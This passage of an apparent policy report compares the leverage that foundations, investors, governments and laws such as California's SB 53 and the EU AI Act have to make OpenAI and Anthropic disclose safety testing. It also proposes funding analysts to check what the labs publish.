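OpenAI's restructuring left the OpenAI Foundation in control of the company, a power that outside philanthropists lack. The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation could tell the company to publish its safety tests and could replace directors who refused, so it wouldn't need to withhold a grant.

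But the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, on those figures, if a disclosure cut OpenAI's value by 1%. It gave away about $41 million in 2025 and has approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the past eight months, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026). The loss would therefore exceed all of those recent commitments. The Foundation lists AI resilience, its work on reducing AI's risks, as one of its three priority programmes, but its ability to fund that work depends heavily on the success of the company whose risks may need attention.

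The Foundation and the company also had nearly the same directors when OpenAI restructured in 2025, so the Foundation is probably well informed but less likely to overrule the company in public. It doesn't appear to have ordered OpenAI to disclose anything the company wanted to keep private. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, among other groups. If the committee published its findings on the dismissals, that would help show how the Foundation intends to use its power. An outside funder can ask the committee to publish them but has nothing to withhold if it refuses.

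Ordinary investors have even less control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a company owned by its seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Even if every other shareholder voted for more disclosure, the founders could outvote them. The business partners that have invested in Anthropic mostly hold non-voting shares.

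The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they wouldn't lose money if a disclosure lowered the share price. This makes the trust better placed than the OpenAI Foundation to push for disclosure. But it also means that a philanthropist can't use money to influence the trustees and could only try to persuade them.

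Investors have the most power while a company still needs their money. OpenAI is in the middle of a funding round and plans to go public in 2027, so a large investor could make disclosure a condition of investing. This would be expensive for a philanthropist. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1% of OpenAI costs $12.5 billion, and Coefficient's $1 billion would buy 0.08%. Owning shares would also give a philanthropist a reason to want bad news kept private.

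Investors as a group do have a legal right to disclosure. A company that offers shares to the American public has to publish its accounts and risks, and buyers can sue it over false statements. This is how outsiders learned about Anthropic's computing commitments and who controls its board. OpenAI is private, and estimates of its revenue have varied widely. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) put it at nearly $70 billion a year at the start of October, but a week later the *Financial Times* reported $50 billion net. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of revenue, but the public had no accounts to check the estimates against.

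Financial disclosure works well partly because investors have money at stake and read it closely. But it covers only what could hurt them, so a test result showing that a model can help attackers would belong in a prospectus only if it threatened the business.

### Governments as customers and shareholders

A government can make disclosure a condition of buying AI. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic now takes in more than that in a day, so losing the contract would hurt it little more than losing a very large grant.

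Companies may care much more about the government's general goodwill, since the government also writes their regulations and controls exports. OpenAI offered the US government 5% of its shares to win the Trump administration's support, according to a *Financial Times* story covered by УНН in *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026). At November's valuation, those shares would be worth $62.5 billion, or about 390 times the Resolution grant. The offer gives some idea of how a government's influence compares with a philanthropist's, though it isn't a completed deal. If the government accepted, it would have a conflict of interest like the Foundation's, because an embarrassing disclosure would lower the value of its shares.

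The US government has made some use of its buying power. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask sellers of large language models for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which is a short description of a model and its tests. Companies can usually meet this request with documents they have already written, and the agency, which receives them as a customer, has no particular reason to share them. A more useful clause would require the seller to publish enough detail for someone else to repeat its tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish safety results without that detail.

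### What laws add

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Besides the reports and redaction rules described in the previous section, it requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in six and a half minutes, so if a company cared only about the fine, the law would give it less reason to disclose than a large grant would.

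The law has other advantages. A company can't decline it, and a public finding that a developer broke a safety law might drive away customers or help someone suing the developer. These losses also belong in L, although nobody can estimate them reliably.

A developer could lose much more money under the European Union's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of its rules on general-purpose models. On revenue of $81 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion. Even if a company thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum, its expected loss would be $243 million, more than it could lose by forfeiting a grant the size of Resolution's.

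Developers can follow the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply some other way. Much of the documentation goes to the European Commission's AI Office or to businesses that build on the models, not to the public. A developer could therefore comply fully while journalists and researchers learned little. The AI Office, unlike the public, can at least demand more information.

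Neither regime has a long record, and the Commission's power to fine these developers began only in August 2026. In the 2025 index, companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. This is poor evidence that the code worked, because the researchers finished scoring before October 2025, within about three months of the code's publication. The difference probably reflects which companies chose to sign. A better test would score the same companies on the same indicators before and after the duties took effect.

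A legal duty also needs enforcement, as NIH's overdue trial results showed. California and the European Commission could collect more and more documents without enough people to read them.

Philanthropists can pay for people to check what frontier labs disclose, even without any leverage over the labs. Ten analysts at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, or 0.25% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The analysts could compare each developer's safety framework with its later reports, track what it redacts, and ask outside evaluators whether the published results match their own. If a company appeared to have broken its framework, they could send the evidence to a regulator with the power to act on it.
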